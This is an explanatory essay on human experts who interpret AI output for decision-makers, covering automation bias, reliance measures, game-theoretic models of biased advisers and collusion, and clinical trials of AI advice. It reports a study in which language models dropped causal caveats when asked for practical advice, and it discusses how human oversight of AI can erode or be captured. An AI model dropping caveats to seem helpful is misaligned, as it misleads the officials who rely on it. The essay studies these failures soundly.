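# Human intermediaries between advanced AI systems and the officials who act on their advice

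## The person between an AI system and the official who decides

When the person in charge cannot judge an AI system's analysis, organisations often put a human expert between the two. This expert, the intermediary, interprets the system's output and reports to the official, who has the authority to decide and may be a minister, a hospital director or a police chief. Governments rely on this arrangement, and some laws now require human review of automated decisions, but it is less clear whether the arrangement works. A good intermediary leaves the official in control of a decision that the official could not have analysed alone, while a poor one merely signs and passes on the system's conclusions or substitutes their own.

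In national security, a machine-learning classifier might flag several thousand social media accounts as a foreign campaign to disrupt an election. An all-source analyst, who combines secret reporting with whatever else the government knows, reads the result and briefs a minister, who decides whether to publicly accuse the foreign state. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, ran a similar exercise for 16 senior British officials, using invented classifier output. The first step is probably routine by now. In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International, in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, reported that the UK's intelligence agencies are likely using AI to summarise and translate material and to pick out key information.

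In practice, the minister learns very little about the classifier, and only what the analyst chooses to pass on. Under the scheme that Hughes and colleagues describe, the analyst starts with error rates and the origin of the training data, reduces these to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then reduces those to a single confidence rating. Ministers have little time and normally take such ratings at face value.

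### Relaying, checking and adding context

An intermediary may do three jobs. Relaying means reporting the output accurately, including any doubts, in words the official can use. Checking means finding out whether the output is right. Adding context means supplying what the system lacks, such as other sources, the politics of the moment, or the question the official really needs answered. An intermediary can do one of these jobs well and another badly, though people tend to speak of "human review" as if it covered all three.

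An intermediary can fail an official by faithfully relaying an answer that no one has checked. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) shows how this might happen with current language models. Okumura gave four leading models six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. The models held back from a causal claim in 91.7 to 100% of trials when the prompt had an academic framing, but in only 6.7 to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice on the same data. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships brought the caution back in 71.4 to 100% of the cases where Okumura tried it. No human intermediary took part in the experiment, but it suggests that an analyst who forwards the first answer word for word gives the minister a recommendation without its main caveat, and that asking the model to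 reconsider first would probably restore it.

Relaying can fail even when the checking has gone well. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs from his scientific advisers. The advisers were often presenting epidemiological models, not AI output, but he would have had the same difficulty with a probability from an AI system. The analyst can also miss context. Suppose the analyst confirms that the flagged accounts act in concert and reports this clearly, but fails to notice that they belong to a domestic trade union. The minister would then be about to accuse the wrong people, even though the classifier was right about the coordination and the brief was accurate.

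### When the expert could not have done the work

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may miss cultural or political complications that a human would catch, and that catching them depends on the analyst knowing the subject better than the model does, which nobody can guarantee. Superhuman output is an AI result better than the intermediary could have produced. The term is relative to the person, so a translation from Tigrinya is superhuman output for an analyst who reads no Tigrinya.

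When an AI system produces a result that the expert could not have produced, whether the expert can verify it matters more than how clever it is. Finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number may be hopeless for everyone in the building, but anyone with a basic program can multiply the two together and check the answer. Results like this can carry a machine-checkable certificate, which is a proof or test result that a simple, trusted program can verify, so nobody has to trust the AI that produced it. The expert has no such test for a forecast of how a foreign government will react to sanctions over five years. Checking the system's track record or whether other sources agree is useful, but it provides more evidence about the forecaster than about the forecast.

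The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) described this predicament early, in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in the journal *Nature*. It takes the form of an editorial written 25 years after the journal last received a report of original research. Enhanced "metahumans" now do the science and share it by digital neural transfer, and human journals print translations that baffle even their brightest readers. The remaining human scientists work as interpreters, deciphering metahuman papers, taking metahuman devices apart and pointing instruments at metahuman laboratories. The story includes both kinds of superhuman output. Humans confirm by experiment one decipherment, of old work on the genetics of tissue compatibility that they could not have discovered themselves. They also puzzle over neutrinos from a huge collider under the Gobi Desert, using a portable metahuman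 detector they don't understand. Chiang's narrator also defends the interpreters because they may spot applications the metahumans overlook, which is an argument for adding context. The story has no official, and nobody in it has to act on an interpreter's word.

### Automation bias and deskilling

Even an expert who is able to check may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In one study, they and their colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass" cockpits fly scenarios that allowed for two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the election example, an analyst who briefs the minister on a false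 alarm, despite contrary evidence on the desk, makes a commission error. An omission error is harder for the minister to notice because no brief arrives.

The clearest numbers come from a study of 80 undergraduates, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme. The students flew eight simulated flights with 100 events needing a response, and half of them had an automated monitoring aid. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges on the same screen were always right. The aid stayed silent at six events, and aided students missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges. At six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students followed 3.92 times on average. Only one student followed none of the six. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct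 responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right, so an organisation that looked only at the average would have been satisfied with the aid.

In a follow-up with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, Skitka found that having a co-pilot made no difference to omission or commission errors. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's directives did not help either, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who were taught about the two errors beforehand made 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but omission errors did not change. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that another human in the chain means another check, but they do not directly test an intermediary. The co-pilots watched the same screen as the pilots while working through 75 multiplication problems, whereas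 an intelligence analyst has other sources and may have fewer distractions. Inexperience does not fully explain the problem either. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found the related problem of complacency, in which busy operators stop monitoring the machine closely, among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it.

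Skitka's students showed automation bias within a single session, with their abilities intact. Deskilling, the loss of an expert's unaided ability after a period of working with automation, is slower. The worry goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least ready when the machine fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to people who supervise AI agents, and hold that oversight itself wears down the abilities it needs. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and how fast experts lose skills in practice is a separate empirical question. For an intermediary, the important loss would be the ability to check the machine's work. An analyst who can no longer find patterns unaided may still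 be useful if they can recognize a bad pattern when the machine produces one.

### Authority, oversight and capture

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. An official can lose real authority while keeping formal authority, without anyone noticing. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART that sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The briefing treats this as automation bias. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show bias, since officers would also agree often with a tool that was often right. Stronger evidence would come from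 cases where an officer had good reason to disagree.

An intermediary creates more ways for formal and real authority to separate. The minister holds formal authority throughout, but if the minister accepts the analyst's confidence rating without question, much of the real authority belongs to the analyst. If the analyst cannot check the classifier's output and only relays it, real authority has moved to the classifier or to the people who built it.

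Oversight is meaningful when a person can detect a wrong or unwanted AI output and change what is done about it. The EDPS instead counts human involvement as meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions. Both definitions exclude a reviewer who can see a problem but can't do anything about it. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When an analyst briefs a minister, usually the analyst is the one who can detect a problem and the minister is the one who can act on it, so oversight depends on whether the brief includes the analyst's warning.

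An intermediary can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the AI system's leanings, its supplier's interests or the official's wishes instead of reporting accurately. Capture by the system can happen without pressure from anyone, because an analyst who reads a model's drafts all day may begin to frame every question in the model's terms. Capture by the supplier is more familiar from other kinds of regulation. An analyst who depends on the supplier for access, training and error figures has reasons not to quarrel with it.

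The official's influence is perhaps the hardest to resist, because the intermediary's job is to serve the official. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) quotes a modeller at a regional planning body in the western United States who said of local politicians, "I give them what they want." The modeller was talking about how much technical detail to include, and busy readers do need less of it. But an intermediary who gave officials the conclusions they wanted would have been captured by them.

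### Measuring reliance

Researchers need more than an accuracy score to tell a discerning intermediary from a compliant one. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that many experiments now use. Participants give their own answer, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people keep their own answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that the ideal for both is 1, or 100%.

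Suppose an analyst judges whether ten documents are genuine or forged, and the truth later comes out.

| Documents | Analyst's first answer | AI's answer | Analyst's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | wrong | right | right on 3, wrong on 1 |
| 2 | right | wrong | right on 1, wrong on 1 |
| 3 | right | right | right on all 3 |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

RAIR is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, and RSR is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The last two rows count towards neither, because the formulas leave out cases where both parties started out right or both started out wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas from Schemmer and colleagues.

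The analyst began with five right answers and finished with seven, the same number the AI got alone. An analyst who copied the AI every time would also have finished with seven, but with an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. Perfect reliance would have given nine. The two ratios therefore distinguish an analyst who thinks from one who copies, which accuracy alone cannot do.

Real figures are similar to the invented ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians switched to the AI's correct answer in 110 of 171 cases, an RAIR of 64.3%, and kept their own correct answer in 31 of 48, an RSR of 64.6%. Chanda and colleagues reject the idea that the physicians simply deferred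 to the AI, which would have pushed RSR towards zero. But the physicians did give up a correct answer for a wrong one in about a third of the cases where that was possible.

That second ratio is based on only 48 of 736 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. Such samples get smaller as AI improves, because there are fewer cases in which the human is right and the machine is wrong. With superhuman output, the measures may not apply at all, because they require a first answer from the expert and a known correct answer to score it against. An analyst faced with a five-year forecast may have neither.

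### Two links or three

RAIR and RSR also measure reliance only by the person who uses the AI, not by the official whom that person advises. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physician reads the AI's advice and gives the final answer, so the evidence covers only the AI and the physician. Skitka's flight experiments likewise cover only an aid and its operator. Most clinical trials of AI advice have this form. They help show whether an expert can check a machine, but not what happens when the expert must then persuade somebody else. A fuller experiment would measure reliance twice, once when the analyst reads the AI's advice and once when the official reads the analyst's brief.

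Evidence on all three links is scarcer and mostly qualitative. Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, including analysts and assessment staff, in addition to their exercise with officials. They covered the whole chain, but studied its parts separately, and the officials knew that researchers were watching. Planning research described by the Cambridge Judge Business School used 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation at two organisations to follow AI simulations from planners to the public and policymakers. Fieldwork in the Dutch police also covers the managers who receive the advice. These studies show real intermediaries at work, but they seldom have a known right answer to score anyone against.

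## What models of advice passed through an intermediary predict

Whether an intermediary improves on an AI system depends on how often the system is right and on two rates that describe the intermediary. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* the share of its errors that the intermediary corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the intermediary spoils by changing them. If the official accepts whatever the intermediary reports, the share of correct decisions is

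*a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*

The first term is the share of cases in which a correct AI answer survives review, and the second is the share in which the intermediary corrects an AI error. An official who took the AI's answer directly would be right in a share *a* of cases, so the intermediary helps only if the share of errors corrected, (1 − *a*)*r*, exceeds the share of correct answers spoiled, *af*. The analyst who judged ten documents in the example above left accuracy unchanged, correcting one of the AI's three errors and spoiling one of its seven correct answers.

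Suppose an intermediary corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the intermediary raises accuracy to 86%. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same intermediary lowers accuracy to about 94%, because only two answers in a hundred need correcting and the other 98 can be spoiled. The intermediary lowers accuracy whenever the AI's own accuracy, *a*, is above *r*/(*r* + *f*), where *r* is the share of errors corrected and *f* is the share of correct answers spoiled. Here that threshold is about 91%.

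The intermediary's objections also become less reliable. With the weaker AI, the intermediary changes 14 of every hundred answers and improves ten of them. With the stronger AI, the intermediary changes about six and improves only one. When the intermediary and the stronger AI disagree, an official should usually side with the AI. But about 17% of the disputed answers are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest, so an intermediary who would do harm by overruling the AI may still help by flagging answers for a second look.

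Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but officials rarely consider them equally bad. If a missed AI error does harm *M* and a spoiled correct answer does harm *S*, the intermediary reduces expected harm when (1 − *a*)*rM* exceeds *afS*. At 98% AI accuracy, with the same two rates, *M* must be more than 4.9 times *S*. A minister who thinks that falsely accusing a foreign state is ten times as bad as staying silent about a real campaign should therefore keep the analyst, even though the analyst lowers average accuracy.

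The threshold is hard to apply because an accurate AI makes few errors from which to estimate *r*. A thousand past cases from an AI that is right 98% of the time contain only 20 errors. If the analyst caught ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from roughly 27% to 73%, and the break-even cost ratio could be from about 3.4 to 9. Clinical experiments have measured correction and deference, but mostly with AI systems that make many more mistakes.

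### Why the correction rate may fall

The calculation above kept *r* at 50% as the AI improved, but *r* would probably fall. Developers are also likely to notice and remove the errors that an expert notices easily, so the remaining errors are likely to be subtle. An early translation system might produce a garbled sentence that any reader would query, while a later one might produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. If *r* fell to 10% at 98% accuracy, the intermediary would improve accuracy only by spoiling fewer than about 0.2% of correct answers. Meanwhile, *f* may rise, because an expert can mistake a correct answer they don't understand for an error.

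Neither of these things has to happen if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A machine-checkable certificate puts *r* close to 100% and *f* close to zero, however clever the system that found the answer. Here, though, *r* measures only detection. The check can show that an answer is wrong without supplying the right one, and the official then has to wait or decide without it. A five-year forecast comes with no certificate, so the rates depend on how the analyst's own judgement compares with the system's.

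### Adding more reviewers

An organisation that doubts one reviewer may appoint three. If each misses half of the AI's errors and they work independently, all three will miss the same error only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if all three consult the same AI assistant and miss whatever it misses, they will still miss 50% of the errors, the same as one reviewer. If they all missed the same errors in one half of the cases and worked independently in the other half, all three would miss about 31%.

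However, catching more errors is not enough, because independent reviewers also raise more false objections. If an AI is right 98% of the time and three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of its correct answers, the result depends heavily on the voting rule.

| Arrangement | AI errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 5% | 94.1% |
| Three independent reviewers, any one can overturn | 87.5% | 14.3% | 85.8% |
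| Three independent reviewers, majority decides | 50% | 0.7% | 98.3% |
| Three reviewers who all follow the same tool | 50% | 5% | 94.1% |

Only a majority vote of independent reviewers does better than the AI alone, because it cancels out false objections, not because it catches more errors. This advantage disappears if the reviewers all use the same AI tool. The committee would still look like three separate opinions to the official, who sees the signatures but not the software. In Skitka's study, adding a co-pilot made no difference to error rates, which suggests that people's errors can become correlated even without an AI assistant.

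### Cheap talk

The models so far assume that the intermediary makes only honest mistakes and that the official simply accepts the report. Game-theoretic models can cover all three links because they also give each party preferences over the official's final decision. Their predictions are derived mathematically and are little evidence of how often real analysts behave this way.

Models of advice passed through an intermediary build on a model with only two parties. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who has information the receiver needs, but who prefers a somewhat different action from the one that would be best for the receiver. Economists call this communication cheap talk because the messages don't directly affect either party's payoff and the receiver cannot verify them. In equilibrium, where neither party could do better by changing strategy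 alone, the sender divides the possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

Wolitzky (2024) gives the standard example in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides. Let the severity of a foreign influence campaign be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The minister wants the strength of the response to match the severity, the sender wants it to be 0.1 higher, and each party's loss is the square of the distance between the response and what they want. Exact reports cannot be credible, because if the minister believed them, the sender would add 0.1 to each one, and a minister who knew this would stop believing them.

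A report of "low" or "high" can be credible if the boundary between them, *x*, is in the right place. The minister responds to "low" with the average of the low interval, *x*/2, and to "high" with (1 + *x*)/2. A sender who sees a severity of *x* wants a response of *x* + 0.1, and the two responses must be equally far from that value, or the boundary would move. Setting *x* + 0.1 equal to their midpoint, (1 + 2*x*)/4, gives *x* = 0.3, so the minister responds at either 0.15 or 0.65. Three intervals are impossible at a bias of 0.1 because the first boundary would have to lie below zero. At a bias of 0.25 or more, two intervals are also impossible, and the minister learns nothing.

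The minister's expected loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with the two-interval report. If the minister let the sender decide, the response would always be 0.1 too high, and the loss would be only 0.01. In this example, the bias leads to mutual suspicion, which makes the report less precise and leaves the minister with about three times the loss that would result from accepting the bias. This supports following a slightly biased system, but only when the minister can be sure that the bias is slight.

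### Adding an analyst to the chain

The sender may instead report to an analyst who has no other information and who then reports to the minister. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) found that when nobody randomises their messages, such intermediaries cannot improve the information that reaches the end of the chain, and their order makes no difference.

The two-interval example shows how much bias such a chain can tolerate. An analyst who hears "low" expects a severity of 0.15. Because the message is coarse, the analyst can exaggerate only by changing it to "high", which would move the minister's response from 0.15 to 0.65. An analyst would prefer that only if they wanted the response to be more than 0.25 higher than the minister does. An analyst with a bias of 0.2, twice the sender's, would therefore relay the message faithfully. With a bias of 0.3, the analyst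 would always report "high", the minister would learn to ignore the reports, and the loss would return to 0.083.

Intermediaries can improve communication when they randomise. An analyst who sometimes turns a "high" into a "low" makes exaggeration less rewarding for the sender, who may then be willing to draw finer distinctions. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes this effect in a chain of a junior official, a senior official and a minister. A senior official whose bias is opposite to the junior's filters the junior's reports out of self-interest, which leaves the minister better informed. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction as the expert can improve information transmission* shows that the biases need not be opposite. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved that for any bias between the sender and the receiver, there is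 some self-interested mediator who serves the receiver as well as the best neutral one could.

A mediator helps only slightly when the sender's bias is small. Maria Goltsman and colleagues showed in 2009 that, in the uniform example, no mediator can bring the receiver's loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3, where *b* is the bias. At a bias of 0.1 this is 0.030, compared with 0.031 for direct talk. At a bias of 0.3, when direct talk conveys nothing, a mediator can reduce the loss from 0.083 to 0.070. Ivanov's *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk* (2014) gives a general condition for mediation to help in such cases. The right mediator would be hard to find in practice, because the minister would have to know the sender's bias and appoint someone whose own bias offsets it by the right amount. An analyst who randomly changed reports would also be hard to defend before an inquiry.

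When the first sender is an AI system, the assumption most likely to fail is that the sender's bias is fixed and known to everyone. The minister in the example interprets "high" correctly only by knowing that the sender exaggerates by 0.1. A language model's developers may not know its bias, and the bias may change with the wording of the request, as it did when Okumura's models dropped their caution about causes when asked for practical advice. The model may also not be trying to influence the minister, in which case its errors would follow no strategy that the minister could work out and correct for.

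An AI system also differs from the sender in this model because its developer fixes much of its behaviour beforehand, in training, whereas a human adviser decides what to report after seeing the facts. This is closer to what economists call Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for disclosing information and the receiver knows the rule. Wolitzky points out that a sender can achieve more with such a commitment than without it. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, found that adding one uninformed mediator never benefits the sender, but adding a second sometimes does. If a supplier could tune its system to steer a minister, a second layer of briefing might therefore help the supplier. For this result to apply, though, the minister would again need to know the rule, and few ministers know how a supplier trained its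 system.

In the cheap-talk models, the main protection against capture is to keep the parties' preferences close. For an AI system, this means measuring its biases before relying on it and choosing analysts who don't share them to an extreme degree. Migrow (2018), in *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, adds that a manager can choose who reports to whom, and does best by grouping employees with similar biases. The official can also compare separate reports. Wolitzky describes equilibria in which two senders tell the truth because any disagreement would lead the receiver to act in a way both dislike. Debate between AI systems also relies on rivalry between advisers. Comparing reports loses its value if the advisers are copies of one model, just as three reviewers using one tool are no better than a single reviewer.

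### A supervisor with a reason to stay silent

Cheap-talk models leave out money and favours, which matter more for capture by a supplier. Tirole (1985) made them central to his model of a three-level hierarchy in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal the following year. A worker makes parts, a supervisor tests a sample for faults, and the principal, who sees only that the parts have arrived, relies on the supervisor's report.

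If the principal can see every payment in the organisation, the easy solution is to pay the supervisor a fixed wage, so that the supervisor gains nothing by lying, and to base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report. This fails if the worker and supervisor can make private payments to each other. Whenever a bad report would cost the worker money, both gain if the supervisor hides the faults and they share what the worker saves. In Tirole's example the supervisor becomes useless, so the principal would not hire one at any wage. Tirole notes that this extreme result depends on the principal observing only delivery. A principal who later observes something connected with quality, such as customer complaints, can tie the supervisor's pay to that.

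Tirole expected the hidden rewards to be mostly non-monetary. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little. An AI supplier could reward an analyst with early access to new models, help with awkward technical problems, or the prospect of a job.

The principal can prevent the deal by making an honest report worth more to the supervisor than silence. Suppose the principal is an official, the supervisor is an analyst, and a supplier would lose £2 million if the analyst reported a serious flaw. Favours are an inefficient way to pay people, so suppose also that the analyst values each pound the supplier spends on them at 30 pence. The supplier can then offer favours worth at most £600,000 to the analyst, and the official would have to make the report worth at least that much,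 through pay, promotion or protection. Few public bodies could do that. It is easier for them to reduce the amount at stake by splitting contracts among several suppliers, or to make favours harder to deliver by barring analysts from later working for suppliers.

Rewarding reports of flaws also gives the analyst a reason to invent them, so the remedy works best when the analyst can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a supervisor who monitors a worker's effort and showed that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's reports are "hard" information, meaning they can be withheld but not forged. A test that makes a classifier fail for anyone who runs it would be hard information, unlike an analyst's feeling that the classifier is unreliable.

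Tirole's model assumes that the agent under supervision bargains, which is the assumption that fits an AI system least well. A classifier has no money and makes no deals, so the supplier has to take its place in the model, and the supplier may not know what the analyst has found. An analyst may also keep quiet without any deal. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) considers a supervisor whom the worker pays to stop monitoring, as opposed to one who hides what monitoring has revealed. An analyst who accepts a system's output without checking it gets much the same benefit, in hours saved, without anyone having to offer it, so an investigator looking for corrupt payments would find none.

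Tirole also argued that long relationships make secret deals easier to sustain, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Rotating analysts would limit capture by a supplier, but it would probably also lower *r*, since it takes time to learn where a particular system fails. The model also predicts that organisations will protect themselves with impersonal rules and leave the middle level little discretion. *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) argues for the opposite remedy, because giving middle managers more discretion prevents collusion between them and the workers below. For AI advice, the choice is between an analyst who fills in a fixed checklist and one who may reject an output outright, and theory alone does not settle it.

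### How the better-informed party gains real authority

Officials can lose control simply because they are busy and the advice is good, even when the report is unbiased and there is no hidden payment. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal who has the right to choose among several projects and an agent who investigates them and recommends one. With probability *E*, the principal learns enough to choose alone. Otherwise the principal accepts any recommendation the agent makes, because a random choice could be disastrous and the agent's favourite is at least acceptable. The agent then has real authority, and the principal has only formal authority.

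How hard the principal investigates depends on the probability *e* that the agent has found a good project and on the congruence between agent and principal. Congruence, written α, is the share of the best possible benefit that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite project. If the best project is worth *B*, investigating personally gains the principal (1 − α*e*)*B*, and the principal continues until the burden of further effort exceeds that gain. A rational principal therefore investigates less when the advice is better.

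For example, a minister might expect 80% of the possible benefit from whatever the advisers recommend (α = 0.8). If the cost of investigating rises with the square of the effort, and the minister would investigate everything without advisers, then *E* equals 1 − α*e*. When the advisers find a good option half the time, the minister investigates successfully in 60% of cases, and their recommendation decides the outcome in 20%. If an AI system raises the advisers' success rate to 95%, the minister investigates successfully in only 24% of cases, and the recommendation decides the outcome in 72%. The minister's legal powers stay the same, and the minister's expected benefit, after the cost of investigating, rises from 0.58*B* to 0.79*B*.

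The danger is that the minister misjudges congruence. If the stronger advice delivers only 40% of the possible benefit, and the minister keeps trusting it as if it delivered 80%, the expected benefit falls to 0.50*B*, which is less than the weaker advisers provided. A minister who knew the true figure would look harder and get 0.57*B*. Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal knows how congruent the agent is, and the loss in this example comes entirely from dropping that assumption.

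Another of Aghion and Tirole's assumptions fails more clearly for an AI system. They assume that an agent works less hard on proposals the principal may overrule, and this is their main reason for a principal to hold back. But an official or analyst can investigate and reject as many of a classifier's outputs as time allows without making the next one worse, so the usual argument for leaving a capable subordinate alone does not apply to the classifier. It still applies to the analyst, who may stop looking for problems if the minister never acts on the warnings.

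In the model, an official who has many matters to decide, or little time for each, investigates less and so loses control. Getting involved late can also weaken control. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report usually have to accept it. Sharing responsibility among several superiors may not help, because each is tempted to rely on the others, and in some versions of the model this reduces the total amount of checking.

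Aghion and Tirole's analysis of communication applies to the brief an analyst gives a minister. Suppose the analyst has background information that would make it easier for the minister to investigate. Sharing it makes the minister more likely to find the best option personally, but that option might give the analyst only, say, 80% of the benefit of the analyst's own favourite. Withholding it makes the analyst's recommendation more likely to prevail, which is worth more the more often the analyst has a good one. An analyst who finds a good option half the time gains by sharing the information. If an AI system raises that figure to 95%, the same analyst gains by withholding it. A minister can weaken this incentive by developing a reputation for overruling the analyst only on important matters, because the analyst then loses less by sharing.

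## Experiments with clinicians who receive AI advice

Radiologists and pathologists are true intermediaries because they interpret a scan or tissue sample and report to the treating doctor, who decides what to do for the patient. Pathologists, for example, estimate what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that if this estimate is too high, a genetic test on the sample may give a false negative, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

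Most other participants in trials of AI advice are physicians who diagnose a case and choose the next step themselves, so they act as both intermediary and official. The experiments with radiologists and pathologists also cover only two links, because no treating doctor reads the specialist's answer. These trials can measure how often a person corrects an AI system's errors (*r* in the formula above) and how often the person replaces its correct answers with wrong ones (*f*).

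### Aided physicians and the AI alone

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues allows the fullest comparison. Its AI system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it bases its answer on. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which clinics can host on their own computers, but much stronger models existed by the time the study appeared in August 2026.

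The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Accuracy improved for 37 physicians, stayed the same for eight and fell for one. Readers can work out what happened in each kind of case from the published counts.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 473 | 467 |
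| right | wrong | 48 | 31 |
| wrong | right | 171 | 110 |
| wrong | wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All cases | | 736 | 608 |

CORA alone was right in 644 cases (87.5%), so the aided physicians did better than they had without help but worse than CORA. They corrected 31 of its 92 errors (*r* = 34%) and replaced 67 of its 644 correct answers with wrong ones (*f* = 10%). CORA's accuracy was above the break-even point for these rates, about 76%, so the physicians' review lowered accuracy. The review would still have reduced harm if accepting a wrong answer from CORA did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

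In 67 cases, CORA was correct but the physician's final answer was wrong. In 61 of these, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's. In the other six, the physician started with the correct answer and abandoned it.

The 44 cases in which the physician and the AI both started out wrong are the most worrying for superhuman output, because no physician ended up right in any of them. The physicians caught an error only when they had already answered correctly. An expert who can catch errors only this way will catch none when the system works beyond what the expert knows. But these were exam-style questions, and the physicians were told not to look anything up or ask a colleague. A specialist at work could do both, and might find an error without already knowing the answer.

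Chanda and colleagues also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence by its own test, and these made up less than half of the original set. CORA may be less accurate on questions that weren't selected this way, which would make human review more worthwhile.

### When a citation looks convincing

The physicians' reliance on CORA depended heavily on whether they thought its citations supported its answer.

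| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Trusting a supported answer was generally sensible, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physician raters found a supportive citation and on 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when it did not. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians took passages about the right disease or drug as proof of the answer, though such passages may not establish the claim.

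With so few cases, the RSR could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53% for supported answers and from 79% to 100% for unsupported ones. The gap is therefore probably real, but its cause is less certain. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its sources more generously. An experiment that randomly attached good or bad citations to the same answers could settle this.

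### Planting errors

Good AI systems make few mistakes, so researchers often plant some. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first two columns of figures below come from the study, and the last two apply the formula above to them.

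| Radiologists | Right when suggestion was right | Right when suggestion was wrong | Right overall | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 72% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have graded 70% of the mammograms correctly. Only the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, did better, and only by about one percentage point. All three groups also gave a wrong grade to almost a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion, so they were not simply copying.

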